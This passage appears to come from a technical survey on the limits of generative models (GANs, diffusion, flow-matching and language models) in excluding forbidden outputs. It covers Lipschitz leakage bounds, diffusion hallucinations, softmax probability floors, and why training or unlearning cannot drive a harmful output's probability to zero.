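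leakage ≥ 2Φ(W/L) − 1.

With W = 1, the leakage is at least 8 percent for L = 10 and 0.8 percent for L = 100. Reducing it to one in a million requires an L of about 800,000. For small leakages the bound is close to 0.8 × W/L, so each tenfold reduction requires a generator ten times as steep.

Suppose the allowed outputs are all numbers up to −W and all numbers from W upward. The linear generator g(z) = Lz, with a single Gaussian latent z, attains the bound. Its output is forbidden when z lies between −W/L and W/L, which has probability exactly 2Φ(W/L) − 1. No continuous generator with the same Lipschitz constant and equal probability on each side of the gap can have less leakage. The generator that illustrated universal approximation in the previous section has the same leakage.

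The number of dimensions doesn't appear in the bound, because a ramp can use one latent coordinate and ignore the rest. The previous section's bound for invertible generators came from a small ball of latents and fell to about 10⁻¹⁵⁰ in a hundred dimensions. Here the latents that produce forbidden outputs fill a slab of latent space, and the minimum stays at 8 percent. Salmona and colleagues caution that dimension may still matter indirectly. Distances between real data points tend to grow with the number of dimensions, so the gaps, and the steepness needed to cross them, probably grow too.

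If a generator rarely uses one of the sets, it produces fewer forbidden outputs overall but more for each output in the rare set. If a generator with L = 10 and W = 1 places 99 percent of its outputs in one set, the same argument shows that at most 0.58 percent can land in the other and at least 0.42 percent must be forbidden, or about seven forbidden outputs for every ten in the rare set. When the generator uses both sets equally, there can be fewer than two forbidden outputs for every ten in one set.

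The minimum leakage grows with the number of allowed sets. If M sets are equally likely and all at least 2W apart, their extended sets of latents don't overlap, so each extended set has probability at most 1/M. Leakage is then at least 1 − M·Φ(Φ⁻¹(1/M) − W/L).

| Number of allowed sets | Minimum leakage, L = 10W | Minimum leakage, L = 100W |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 16.4% | 1.7% |
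| 100 | 23.7% | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 28.9% | 3.3% |

Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Disconnected Manifolds*, reached similar results earlier for precision, the share of generated outputs that the true data distribution could also have produced. Their inequality for two equally likely sets gives a minimum leakage of 7.9 percent for L = 10 and W = 1, almost the same as the exact bound. They also prove that, under some conditions on how the sets divide the latent space, precision falls to zero as the number of sets grows, though the table suggests that it falls slowly.

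*Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026) examines how many separate groups of actions a robot controller can cover. The number of groups that can each receive more than a given probability grows with the ratio of the Lipschitz constant to the distance between groups.

Salmona and colleagues also give a lower bound on the total variation distance between a model and a target that lies on two separate sets. If the larger set has a share λ of the target's probability, the distance is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(λ) + W/L) − λ, even if the generator splits its probability between the two sets in the wrong proportions. For equal shares, L = 10 and W = 1, this bound is 0.04. The distance is actually at least about 0.08 for any such generator, and they acknowledge that their bounds aren't tight.

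As with invertible generators, a nearly empty gap has much the same effect as an empty one. Suppose the target is an equal mixture of two Gaussians, each with a standard deviation of 1, whose means are D apart. Salmona and colleagues prove that a generator that matches this target exactly must have a Lipschitz constant of at least exp(D²/8). This bound is about 90 for means 6 apart and about 5 × 10²¹ for means 20 apart.

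### What trained models do

Salmona and colleagues trained a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model, which turns noise into data in many small steps, on 50,000 numbers from two such humps. When the means were 20 apart, the VAE produced many numbers in between. The GAN left the gap nearly empty but missed parts of the humps. The diffusion model avoided both problems. They then compared the share of outputs in the middle region with the minimum that their theorem allows for each generator's measured Lipschitz constant. The VAE and the GAN were both at this minimum. Training had evidently reduced the leakage as far as the networks' steepness allowed, so further training could reduce it only by making them steeper.

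Developers often limit a GAN's steepness to make training more stable. When Salmona and colleagues used spectral normalization to keep the generator's Lipschitz constant below 1, the GAN produced only one of the two humps. They also trained GANs with a penalty that held the constant near 5, 15 or 25. Both humps began to appear as the constant rose, but the GAN also became more likely to collapse onto a small part of the data.

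The diffusion model's network had a much smaller Lipschitz constant than the GAN's generator and still put less probability in the gap. Salmona and colleagues suggest that this is because the model applies its network many times, so the whole process can be far steeper than the network alone. The sampler as a whole is still a continuous function of all the noise it uses, so the lemma applies, and a histogram can't reveal a one-in-a-million chance of landing in the gap. Their description of diffusion models as free of the limitation is therefore too strong for exact exclusion. In a test on noisy copies of a handwritten 3 and a handwritten 7, the diffusion model again produced no visible mixtures, but it got the proportions of the two digits wrong.

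A generator has to cross a gap steeply to keep its leakage small, so Tanielian and colleagues predicted that the worst outputs would come from the latents where the generator is steepest. They trained a GAN on nine Gaussian clusters in the plane and ranked its outputs by steepness. The flattest 70 percent lay almost entirely on the clusters. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the steepest outputs included shapes halfway between a 0 and a 6. But discarding the steepest 20 percent raised the measured precision only from 91.2 to 93.3 percent, and it lowered the share of real data that the model covered from 93.7 to 91.8 percent. Steepness is therefore a rough guide to which images are bad. This may be partly because precision here depends on distances between features that a classifier computes, and those distances don't mark a sharp edge between allowed and forbidden images.

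Researchers disagree about whether image data has gaps. Luzi and colleagues argue that handwritten 1s and 7s run into each other, while Tanielian and colleagues consider it likely that digits form separate sets. Salmona and colleagues regard the question as open for natural images, and suggest that GANs' good results on photographs of faces may mean those data have no wide gaps. For a robot, an engineer can measure the gap, because it comes from the shape of the kitchen island or the limits of a joint.

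For robot controllers, Soh and Lim prove a version of the bound that requires the Lipschitz constant L to hold only for latents within a distance R of the origin. If pᵢ is the probability that a latent lies in this ball and produces an output in the i-th allowed set, then

leakage ≥ Σᵢ [Φ(Φ⁻¹(pᵢ) + W/L) − pᵢ] − P(‖Z‖ > R).

The last term accounts for latents outside the ball, where the network may be steeper. With two latent coordinates and R = 3, this term is 1.1 percent, so the bound is uninformative for two equally likely sets once L exceeds about 70W. A larger R shrinks the term but may raise L, because the larger ball may include regions where the network is steeper.

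Soh and Lim tested the bound on a plane with parallel safe strips and forbidden gaps of width 2W between them. They trained a diffusion model and a flow-matching model for 100,000 steps on safe points only. They then drew a million samples from each model and estimated its steepness L at 2,048 latents within 3 units of the origin. The leakage rose roughly in proportion to the number of strips and also grew with W/L, as the theorem predicts. The steepness estimates may be too low, because the sampled latents can miss the steepest part of the seam.

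### When the allowed set is thin

An allowed set can be hard to hit even if it has no gaps. A robot hand that grasps a mug from the side can approach from any angle and at a range of heights, but it must match the remaining coordinates to within a tolerance δ. Soh and Lim describe such a grasp with seven numbers. The ideal grasps form a two-dimensional surface in this seven-dimensional space, and the allowed grasps lie within δ of it. Making the tolerance ten times tighter reduces the volume of the allowed set about 100,000-fold, because the set becomes ten times thinner in five of the seven dimensions. The generator must then raise its average density there by the same factor to keep the same share of outputs in the set.

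There are two ways to do this. The generator can squeeze a large volume of latents into a small volume of outputs, or it can send many separate latents to the same output. Soh and Lim call these "collapse" and "fold". They consider a generator with as many latent coordinates as output coordinates, d in total, and an ideal surface of dimension k. If the leakage is at most η and δ is small enough, then

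N · σ⁻ᵈ ≥ (1 − η)/(Cρ) · δ⁻⁽ᵈ⁻ᵏ⁾.

N is the largest number of latents that share an output in the allowed set, and σ is the smallest factor by which the generator scales short distances there. The constant C depends on the surface, and ρ is the highest density of the latent distribution. As δ shrinks, the right side grows without limit, so the generator leaks more unless N grows or σ shrinks enough.

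An invertible flow can't fold, so N is 1 and it has to squeeze. Suppose the allowed set is a strip in the plane with half-width δ = 0.01, and the generator multiplies a standard Gaussian latent by s to get the coordinate across the strip. The leakage is 32 percent for s = 0.01, 0.24 percent for s = 0.0033 and 0.00006 percent for s = 0.002. Making s five times smaller therefore cuts the leakage to less than one in a million. The same reduction across a gap would require making the generator hundreds of thousands of times as steep.

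A continuous generator can exclude forbidden outputs exactly even when the allowed strip is thin. If it clips the coordinate to the range from −0.01 to 0.01, it never leaves the strip. Clipping completely collapses whole ranges of latents to a single edge value, and Soh and Lim's inequality doesn't cover this case because it requires σ to be positive.

Squeezing and stretching are easier over many small steps because their factors multiply. A generator that shrinks the coordinate across the strip by 10 percent at each step reaches s = 0.002 after 59 steps. Soh and Lim use this to derive a minimum number of steps for flow-like generators. If no step shrinks any distance by more than 10 percent, every tenfold tightening of the mug tolerance adds about 16 steps to the minimum. For stretching, twenty steps that each double distances give a Lipschitz constant of about a million, which is enough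 to reduce the leakage across the two-set gap below one in a million, though some leakage remains after any finite number of such steps.

Soh and Lim trained a diffusion model and a flow-matching model on ideal grasps in a simulated version of the mug task. The share of forbidden grasps rose sharply as they tightened the tolerance. When they increased the number of sampling steps, each step squeezed less on average, which is consistent with the models spreading the squeezing over many steps.

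### Dropping, stretching and choosing

A model can avoid leaking across a gap by using only one of the allowed sets. This may be acceptable for a robot, which loses nothing by always passing the island on the left if both sides are safe. It is a failure for a model that should reproduce the variety in its data, and training can cause it unintentionally. Khayatkhoei and colleagues explain that a GAN has to balance covering all the data against producing outputs between the groups, and may drop some groups to reduce the outputs in between. Nearly dropping a group doesn't remove the leakage, because the lemma applies as long as a single latent still reaches that group.

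A steeper generator keeps all the groups but never reaches zero leakage, and its outputs become very sensitive to the latent near the seam. Soh and Lim note that developers usually want smooth controllers, which train more stably and give similar movements for similar latents. According to the 2026 study of robot controllers, diffusion and flow-matching controllers must do much of the stretching near the end of sampling.

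The remaining option is to make a discrete choice, such as flipping a coin to choose left or right, and then run a separate continuous generator for that side. No path of latents connects the two cases, so the connectedness argument no longer applies. Khayatkhoei and colleagues do this with a collection of generators and also learn how often to use each one. If there are too few generators, some must still cover several groups and produce outputs in the gaps between them. *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation* (2026) makes a similar point about latent distributions with several clusters. If there are fewer clusters than classes of data, some clusters have to contain a transition between classes.

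A discrete choice makes zero leakage possible but does not guarantee it. If the generator for the left side is a standard normalizing flow, it still gives every open region positive probability. Soh and Lim suggest that a robot's high-level planner could choose the side before the continuous part of the controller runs, but avoiding failures then depends on the planner.

The generator itself can also contain the jump. *Morphological Flow Matching* uses a generator that outputs the latent plus twice the gradient of a learned function. Because that function is a ReLU network, its gradient can jump. On eight Gaussian clusters in the plane, this generator separated the clusters in one step, though a few isolated points remained in the gaps. The one-step continuous generators in the comparison left bridges of points between the clusters. A jump removes the topological obstacle, but training still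 has to put the jump in the right place and keep the outputs on each side within the allowed set.

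## Diffusion and flow-matching models

Diffusion and flow-matching models often take between ten and a thousand steps to produce an output. The sampler's last step mostly determines whether such a model can give a region of outputs exactly zero probability.

### How the samplers work

To train a diffusion model, developers mix each data point x₀ with Gaussian noise ε:

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε.

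The number aₜ falls from almost 1 at step 1 to almost 0 at the final step, often step 1,000, where xₜ is practically pure noise. A network learns to predict the noise ε from xₜ and t. Dividing its prediction by −√(1 − aₜ) gives an estimate of the score, which points toward places where the noisy data are denser.

Sampling runs in the opposite direction. The standard sampler, DDPM, starts from pure Gaussian noise and repeats

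xₜ₋₁ = μ(xₜ, t) + σₜ z

until it reaches x₀, the output. The function μ removes part of the predicted noise and rescales the result, and z is fresh Gaussian noise at each step.

A flow-matching model learns a velocity instead. In training, developers draw a noise point and a data point independently, join them with a straight line, and teach the network the direction at points along the line. Many of these lines cross, and the network learns their average direction. *Morphological Flow Matching* explains that this averaging can bend the paths, so accurate sampling takes many steps. To sample, a solver starts from a Gaussian latent x and repeatedly replaces it with x + h · v(x, t), where v is the learned velocity and h is the step length. Diffusion models also have a deterministic sampler of this kind, which computes its velocity from the score.

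### What the last step decides

If the sampler adds Gaussian noise at every step, including the last, it gives every region with volume a positive probability. Given x₁, the output is a Gaussian draw centered on μ(x₁, 1), and a Gaussian has positive density everywhere. Averaging over x₁ keeps the density positive. This argument doesn't require the network to be continuous or invertible, so it holds for any weights. The probability can still be tiny. For example, if the outputs are single numbers, σ₁ is 0.01, and the forbidden region lies at least 1 away from every value that μ takes, the probability of a forbidden output is below 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰.

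Many implementations add no noise at the last step. The output is then μ(x₁, 1), which at this step equals the network's estimate of the clean data point. The noise from earlier steps still gives x₁ a positive density everywhere. By the lemma on open regions, a sampler with a continuous network gives an open region zero probability exactly when no x₁ produces an estimate in that region.

*On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models* (Chen, 2025) studies a case in which the training data are only the two numbers −1 and 1. If x is one of them plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the best estimate of the clean number is tanh(x/σ²). A sampler that ends with this estimate gives exactly zero probability to everything above 1 or below −1, but positive probability to every interval between them. If x has the correct distribution for its noise level, the output lands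 between −0.9 and 0.9 with probability 10 percent for σ = 0.5 and about 3 × 10⁻²³ for σ = 0.1.

A deterministic sampler adds no noise after the start. If the velocity is Lipschitz and the solver follows it exactly, the full-support theorem applies, so every open region has positive probability. *Multimodal Scientific Learning Beyond Diffusions and Flows* (2026) describes the result as thin "filaments" or bridges of probability between separate groups of outputs.

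Real solvers take finite steps, which can change which regions have zero probability. For example, the velocity tanh(x) − x is Lipschitz, so following it exactly from a Gaussian latent leaves no interval empty. But a solver that takes one step of length 1 outputs x + tanh(x) − x = tanh(x), which always lies between −1 and 1. With two steps of length ½, the outputs cover the whole line. In general, if the velocity has Lipschitz constant L and the step length h satisfies hL < 1, each step is invertible and reaches the whole space, for the same reason as a layer of a residual flow. Longer steps can fold space and miss some regions. They are still continuous, so if the sampler reaches two groups of outputs, it must also give positive probability to a barrier between them.

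Latent diffusion models run their diffusion steps on compressed codes, then pass the final code through a decoder to get an image. An open region of images has probability zero only if no code the sampler can reach decodes into it.

### What a perfect score would do

Pidstrigach (2022), in *Score-Based Generative Models Detect Manifolds*, proves that a diffusion model with the true score at every noise level, run until the noise reaches zero, gives zero probability to every set that has zero probability under the data distribution, including everything outside the data's support. This holds even if the sampler starts from a slightly wrong noise distribution, as samplers do in practice.

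This is because the score pulls harder toward the data as the noise shrinks. At a distance d from the nearest data, with noise of variance σ², the size of the score is roughly d/σ². For d = 0.1, that is 10 at σ = 0.1 and 1,000 at σ = 0.01. A bounded error can't offset a pull that keeps growing. In one example, Pidstrigach used data spread evenly around a circle, started the sampler from a Gaussian with the wrong center, and added a constant downward error to the score. The outputs bunched up on one side, but they all stayed on the circle.

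Practical models don't meet these conditions. Their samplers take a finite number of steps and usually stop at a small positive noise level. Data with any Gaussian noise added have full support, which is one reason developers add it. *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution* (2019) reports that training a score network on small images from the CIFAR-10 collection converged only when the images had a little noise added.

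The network's error is also unbounded. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* points out that the true score must grow without limit near zero noise when the data lie on a thin surface. Dividing the predicted noise by the noise level helps the estimated score grow, but the network's output must still change sharply between one group of data and another. In Chen's two-point example, the correct estimate rises from −1 to 1 with a slope of 1/σ² at the midpoint, which is 100 at σ = 0.1 and 10,000 at σ = 0.01. Errors in this sharp change add little to the training loss, because noisy data almost never fall near the midpoint when σ is small. Networks therefore tend to learn a smoother version.

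### Outputs in the gaps

In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (2024), Aithal, Maini and colleagues were the first to show clearly that a smooth learned score fills gaps in the data. They trained a DDPM on 50,000 numbers from an equal mixture of three Gaussians with means 1, 2 and 3 and standard deviation 0.05. Of the 100 million samples they drew, some fell in the gaps between the Gaussians, where there were no training data. They call outputs in regions where the data density is zero or negligible "hallucinations". During the last 20 or so steps of sampling, the true score jumps between neighboring Gaussians, while the network's score changes gradually. When they ran the same sampler with the true score, they saw no outputs in the gaps.

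The true mixture has positive density in the gaps, so even a perfect model of it would give them some probability. But only about two in a billion of its draws lie more than six standard deviations from every mean, or 0.2 expected draws in 100 million. The experiment shows that the learned score, not the sampler, caused nearly all the leakage.

More training data and more sampling steps both reduced the leakage. Moving the third Gaussian from 3 to 4 also left far fewer samples in the gap next to it. This is consistent with the minimum leakage for continuous generators, 2Φ(W/L) − 1. That minimum grows with the gap's half-width W when the Lipschitz constant L is fixed, but a sampler with many steps can become steeper as the gap widens, which raises L. With 25 Gaussians in a square grid, the stray samples fell only between nearest neighbors.

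Aithal and colleagues found similar errors in images. In one dataset, each image has three columns. The first may contain a triangle, the second a square and the third a pentagon, so no training image shows the same shape twice, but about 5 percent of the generated images did. A model trained on 5,000 photographs of hands generated some hands with extra or missing fingers. They argue that for images the network interpolates between its internal representations, not between pixel values, which is harder to verify than whether a number falls between 1 and 2.

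They also found a way to detect many of these outputs. During sampling, the model's estimate of the final output normally settles down, but for hallucinated outputs it keeps changing. High variance in the estimate over a chosen range of steps therefore suggests a hallucination.

| Data | Hallucinated outputs removed | Valid outputs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Three Gaussians | 95% | 98% |
| Grid of 25 Gaussians | 96% | 95% |
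| Shapes | 95% | 95% |
| Hands | 80% | 81% |

If 5 percent of the shape images are wrong, about 0.3 percent of those left after this filter would be wrong. The hands result comes from only about 130 labeled images. *When to Lock Attention* (2026) uses the same measure for video diffusion.

Chen's two-point example shows how smoothing produces such outputs. Chen replaces the sharp switch in the score with a straight line that ends a distance κσ short of each training point, so a larger κ means a sharper score. The deterministic sampler then carries every point beyond the ends of the line to the nearest training point and spreads the rest over the whole gap. If sampling starts from training data with a little noise added, the share of samples that end up in the gap is about Φ(−κ), which is 16 percent for κ = 1, 0.13 percent for κ = 3 and 0.00003 percent for κ = 5. This share never reaches zero,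 and it doesn't depend on the starting noise level when that level is small. Small networks that Chen trained with a penalty on large weights learned almost exactly this kind of score, and a stronger penalty made it smoother.

### A lower bound on the density near the data

Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, derive a minimum density for a point x at distance δ from the data:

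p(x) ≥ C · exp(−Sδ − Lδ²/2).

C is the lowest density the model gives to any point in the data's support, S bounds the size of the score, and L is the score's Lipschitz constant. The proof bounds how far the log density can fall along the straight line from the nearest data point to x. The score is the slope of the log density, so the log density at first falls at a rate of at most S. That rate can grow by at most L per unit of distance, and integrating this bound over the distance δ gives the exponent.

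For example, let C = 1, S = 5 and δ = 0.5. With L = 20, the density at x is at least exp(−5) = 0.0067. If the outputs are single numbers, a forbidden interval of width 0.1 within this distance of the data has a probability of at least 0.00067. With L = 200, the lower bound on the density falls to about 10⁻¹².

The bound requires the data to have bounded support and the score to be Lipschitz near it. It also requires Gaussian noise at every sampling step to keep C positive, so it doesn't cover samplers with a noise-free last step. The score in the bound is the gradient of the outputs' own log density, but a diffusion network learns the scores of noisy data at many noise levels, so a value of L measured on the network can't be used directly in the formula.

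Bhosale and colleagues define S as the largest score anywhere near the data, which makes L unnecessary because C · exp(−Sδ) is already a valid lower bound. The proof only needs S to bound the score on the data's support, and the example above uses that definition. Even then, a larger L only lowers the guaranteed minimum density and doesn't force the density itself down.

The better evidence for a link between smoothness and leakage comes from experiments. When Bhosale and colleagues made the score of a one-dimensional model smoother, by penalizing large weights or using less training data, more samples fell between the modes. They then added a training penalty that does the opposite and pushes the network toward a steeper score, especially in the late sampling steps. On image datasets with clear rules, they measured the share of invalid images with and without it, using 600 images per model:

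| Dataset | Standard diffusion model | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 29.5% | 3.0% |
| Playing cards | 22.4% | 2.3% |
| Chess positions | 71.0% | 56.0% |
| Handwritten digits | 4.5% | 3.5% |

They summarize the reductions as up to about 25 percent, meaning percentage points. The rate for shapes fell by 26.5 points, about nine tenths of its original value. For playing cards, they also generated new images, discarded the invalid ones, added the rest to the training data and retrained from scratch. By the sixth round, the share of invalid cards had fallen from 8.0 to 1.1 percent. Using more sampling steps made no consistent difference on chess positions, unlike in the experiments with three Gaussians.

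### Sharper scores and memorization

In *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models*, Chandran, Anumasa and Liu (2025) sharpen the score during sampling, without retraining. They estimate the score's second derivatives, which are largest between modes, and subtract a small multiple of them. This cut the number of samples between modes from 250 to 28 out of 100,000 in one dimension, and from 1,627 to 365 in two dimensions.

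On the shapes dataset, the share of images with a repeated shape fell from 6.0 to 2.1 percent, but the share of blank, noisy images rose from 1.3 to 5.3 percent. If the forbidden region includes every invalid image, leakage rose slightly, from 7.9 to 8.0 percent, because the correction moved samples from one part of the region to another.

A more basic difficulty is that the network learns from a finite dataset, so the score that minimizes its loss is the score of the training examples with noise added, not the true score. A sampler that follows this score exactly, down to zero noise, outputs only training examples. Pidstrigach tested this on CIFAR-10 by adding a constant error to the exact score of the 50,000 training images. The sampler then produced nearly white images more often, but each one was almost identical to a training image. Pidstrigach proves that any bounded error leads to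 the same result, so a diffusion model can produce new images only if its error relative to the training examples' score is unbounded.

A model that has memorized its training examples gives zero probability to every region some distance from those examples. This excludes any forbidden outputs there, but the model can't produce anything new. Stopping the sampler early doesn't help much, because a sampler using the exact score then produces training examples with noise added, as Chen notes.

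The smoothing that causes leakage also lets the model generalize. Samples between −1 and 1 are what the developer wants if those points are examples from a continuous range of valid outputs, but they are errors if the points belong to two separate groups. When Chen trained networks on points spaced evenly around a circle, the outputs formed a polygon, with nearly straight lines between neighboring points. With more training points, the polygon came closer to the circle. But the training loss alone doesn't specify which gaps the network should fill.

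The chess experiment suggests that developers can reduce errors without simply pushing the model toward memorization. With the steepness penalty, 77,421 of 190,000 generated boards were both valid and absent from the training data, compared with 60,842 for the standard model. However, sharper scores require more computation. *Multimodal Scientific Learning Beyond Diffusions and Flows* notes that a velocity steep enough to separate modes cleanly makes the differential equation slow and unstable to solve.

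### One-step flows

Developers want to replace the many sampling steps with one, but this fails for an ordinary flow-matching model. At the start, a latent carries no information about which data point it was paired with, so the average direction from the latent points to the mean of the data. One full step therefore sends every latent to that mean. If the data form eight clusters arranged in a circle, every output lands in the empty center.

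One step would be enough if every path were straight and had constant speed. In *One-Shot Generative Flows*, Tsimpos, Sharp and Marzouk (2026) ask when this is possible if training pairs noise and data independently and the velocity must be Lipschitz. They construct such flows between any two Gaussians by adding noise along the lines that join the pairs. They also prove that in many cases no such flow exists for data with well-separated modes.

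In the simplest case, the starting and target distributions are the same and are spread over two separate intervals on the line. If the flow's paths are straight, they can't cross, so each path ends in the interval where it starts. A strip between the intervals then has probability zero at all times. But independent pairing sometimes joins a starting point on the left to an endpoint on the right, and any continuous path between them must cross the strip, which contradicts its having probability zero.

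A more general version covers a Gaussian starting distribution and a target with a little probability in the gap, if the random paths used in training don't move too abruptly. Tsimpos and colleagues prove it only in one dimension. In higher dimensions, their result requires the starting and target distributions to be identical, with two pieces that have unequal probabilities.

These theorems are about the number of steps, not leakage, since any flow with a Lipschitz velocity leaks anyway. They don't rule out one-step models that choose the pairs more carefully or learn the one-step map directly, but that map still leaks if it is continuous and reaches both sides of a gap.

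*Morphological Flow Matching* compares one-step and many-step sampling on CIFAR-10 using FID, which measures how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones (lower is better). Ordinary flow matching scored 350.6 with one step, 14.1 with ten and 4.6 with a hundred. The paper's own generator, whose map can be discontinuous, scored 31.3 with one step. MeanFlow, another one-step method, scored 2.8 with a continuous map. A continuous map can therefore achieve a low FID, and a low FID is no evidence that the gaps between groups of images are empty.

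## Language models and the softmax

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax turns these scores into probabilities that are all positive, so the model can produce any string. Gaps and holes, which limit what a continuous generator can exclude, are irrelevant here.

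### Why no token gets zero

If token v has the logit z_v, its probability is

p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σᵤ exp(z_u),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential of a finite number is always positive. With three tokens and logits of 2, 0 and −10, the probabilities are 88 percent, 12 percent and 0.0005 percent. Lowering the last logit to −100 shrinks its token's probability to about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. Only a logit of minus infinity would make it zero.

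*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) derives the same fact from an optimization problem. The softmax probabilities maximize the average logit plus the entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution is spread. If a token has zero probability, moving some probability to it initially raises the entropy at an infinite rate, which outweighs any finite difference in logits. The maximizing distribution therefore contains no zeros. An alternative called sparsemax replaces the entropy with a quadratic term and can give tokens zero probability.

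A string's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which are all positive, so every string within the model's length limit has positive probability after any prompt. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), even an ungrammatical sequence has a small but nonzero probability. A prompt that forbids a word changes the logits but leaves them finite, so the forbidden word's probability stays positive. Yuan, in *Constraining Probability with Logic*, similarly notes that supplying the model with retrieved documents or training it on human feedback can make errors extremely rare but not impossible.

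Rounding can produce a zero where the softmax formula gives a positive probability. A common 16-bit number format has no positive numbers below about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so a program that stores probabilities in it rounds much smaller ones to zero. But this removes harmless and harmful tokens alike, and a more precise format makes their probabilities positive again.

### A floor that no prompt can lower

For most current models we can also calculate a minimum probability. A token's logit is the dot product of the token's fixed vector w_v and a hidden vector h, which the network computes from the text so far. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) still describes this linear step followed by a softmax as the standard output layer. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) notes that virtually all widely used models normalize h just before the linear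 step.

In the simplest version, the network divides the d coordinates of h by their root mean square, which gives h a length of √d, or very slightly less because the formula includes a small constant to prevent division by zero. Many models then multiply each coordinate by a learned factor, which we can count as part of w_v. The absolute value of a dot product is never greater than the product of the two vectors' lengths, so every logit lies between −B and B, where B is √d times the length of the longest token vector. For example, if d is 4,096 and the longest token vector has length 0.16, then √d is 64 and B is about 10.

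The least likely token has a logit of at least −B, and each of the V terms in the softmax's denominator is at most exp(B). Every token therefore has a probability of at least

exp(−2B)/V,

whatever the prompt. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove this inequality for the softmax inside a Transformer's attention layers, but their proof needs only bounded logits, so it holds for the output layer too.

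With B = 10 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token has a probability of at least exp(−20)/100,000, or about 2 in 10¹⁴. A string of ten tokens, counting the one that ends the text, therefore has a probability of at least that number to the tenth power, or about 10⁻¹³⁷. A computer that drew a billion strings a second for the age of the universe would draw fewer than 10²⁷, so it would almost certainly never draw a given string with a probability that low.

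B usually depends on the trained weights, so more training can lower the floor by making the token vectors longer. Some designs fix B in advance. *Gemma 2* (2024), the report on a family of Google models with a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, describes a final step that squeezes every logit between −30 and 30. The floor is then about 3 in 10³² per token, and no setting of the weights can lower it.

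### Why training alone can't remove an output

Positivity leads to a general argument about training, which rests on five premises:

1. The sampling program draws each token from the model's softmax over the whole vocabulary.
2. Training changes the model's weights and nothing else.
3. The trained weights are finite numbers.
4. Finite weights and a finite prompt produce finite logits.
5. A softmax turns finite logits into positive probabilities, and every output is a finite string of tokens.

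Every string therefore has positive probability after every prompt, regardless of the training data, objective, or duration.

*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a rule against the token "bad". A developer could sample many texts from a model, delete those that contain "bad" and train the model further on the rest. The new model would use the token less often, but its softmax would still give "bad" some probability. Kim and colleagues make the same point about all methods that rely only on further training, including reinforcement learning and training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

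The usual training loss also lowers an unwanted token's logit more weakly as the token's probability falls. When a different token is correct, the derivative of the loss with respect to the unwanted token's logit equals the unwanted token's probability, so at a probability of one in ten billion the derivative is 10⁻¹⁰. Veličković and colleagues suggest that this kind of vanishing derivative may help explain why the differences between logits in trained attention layers stay modest.

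Kim and colleagues also prove a limit that would remain even if a model could output exact zeros. Ideally, a developer would remove the forbidden strings and leave the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. In the proof, each string is a logic puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and only strings with a correct solution are allowed. Once the forbidden strings are removed, a puzzle has positive probability exactly when it has a solution. A model that computed these probabilities token by token in a reasonable time could therefore be used to determine quickly which puzzles are solvable. That is impossible if P ≠ NP, the widely believed conjecture that some problems cannot be solved quickly even though a proposed answer is easy to check.

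The premises about finite weights and logits are hard to dispute for a working network. A developer can more easily drop the first premise by changing how the program draws tokens.

### The model and the sampling rule

The network gives each token a probability, and a separate program uses these probabilities to pick a token. Under greedy decoding, the program always picks the most likely token, so for each prompt one string has probability one and all others have probability zero, unless tokens tie for most likely. Other decoding rules discard only the unlikely tokens. Whether a model can produce a string therefore depends on the decoding rule as well as the weights.

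Many programs also divide the logits by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax. At temperature T, the floor becomes exp(−2B/T)/V, which is positive for every T above zero. In the example with B = 10, the floor is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ at temperature 1, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ at temperature 2, and about 4 × 10⁻²³ at temperature 0.5.

Testing a model under one sampling rule can mislead about how it behaves under another. Unlearning methods try to make a trained model forget private facts, dangerous knowledge or other information. *Leak@k* (2025) notes that most tests of these methods use greedy decoding, and shows that the information can still leak when a user samples many answers. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) finds that current methods mostly suppress the knowledge at the output and leave it in the network's hidden layers. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone can choose a different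 sampling rule, so a zero probability imposed only by the developer's sampling program offers no protection.

### Whether such small numbers matter

A developer may reasonably reply that a probability of 10⁻¹³⁷ is too small to worry about. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) takes a similar position on false answers, as its title indicates. This is clearly right for some outputs. If the forbidden output is a single random 128-bit key that the model has never been given, a blind guess succeeds with probability 3 × 10⁻³⁹, and treating that as zero does no harm.

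But developers usually want to exclude a meaning, such as instructions for making a poison, and very many strings can express it. The probability of the meaning is the sum of the probabilities of those strings. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, consider a passage of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000. More than 10¹² strings differ from it in at most two tokens, not counting paraphrases.

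The large number of possible strings doesn't by itself answer the objection. In the example with B = 10, there are 10⁵⁰ strings of ten tokens, but if each had only its minimum probability, their total probability would be about 10⁻⁸⁷. The objection fails only when some forbidden strings are far more likely than this minimum, and there are good reasons to expect that some are.

A string reaches its floor only if every token in it is as unlikely as possible, even given the tokens before it. Real text is more predictable than that. In an example from *Leak@k*, drawing the first token of a sensitive answer made the next ones much more likely. If the first of ten tokens has the minimum probability of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ and each of the other nine has probability 0.9, the string has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻¹⁵, more than 10¹²² times its floor.

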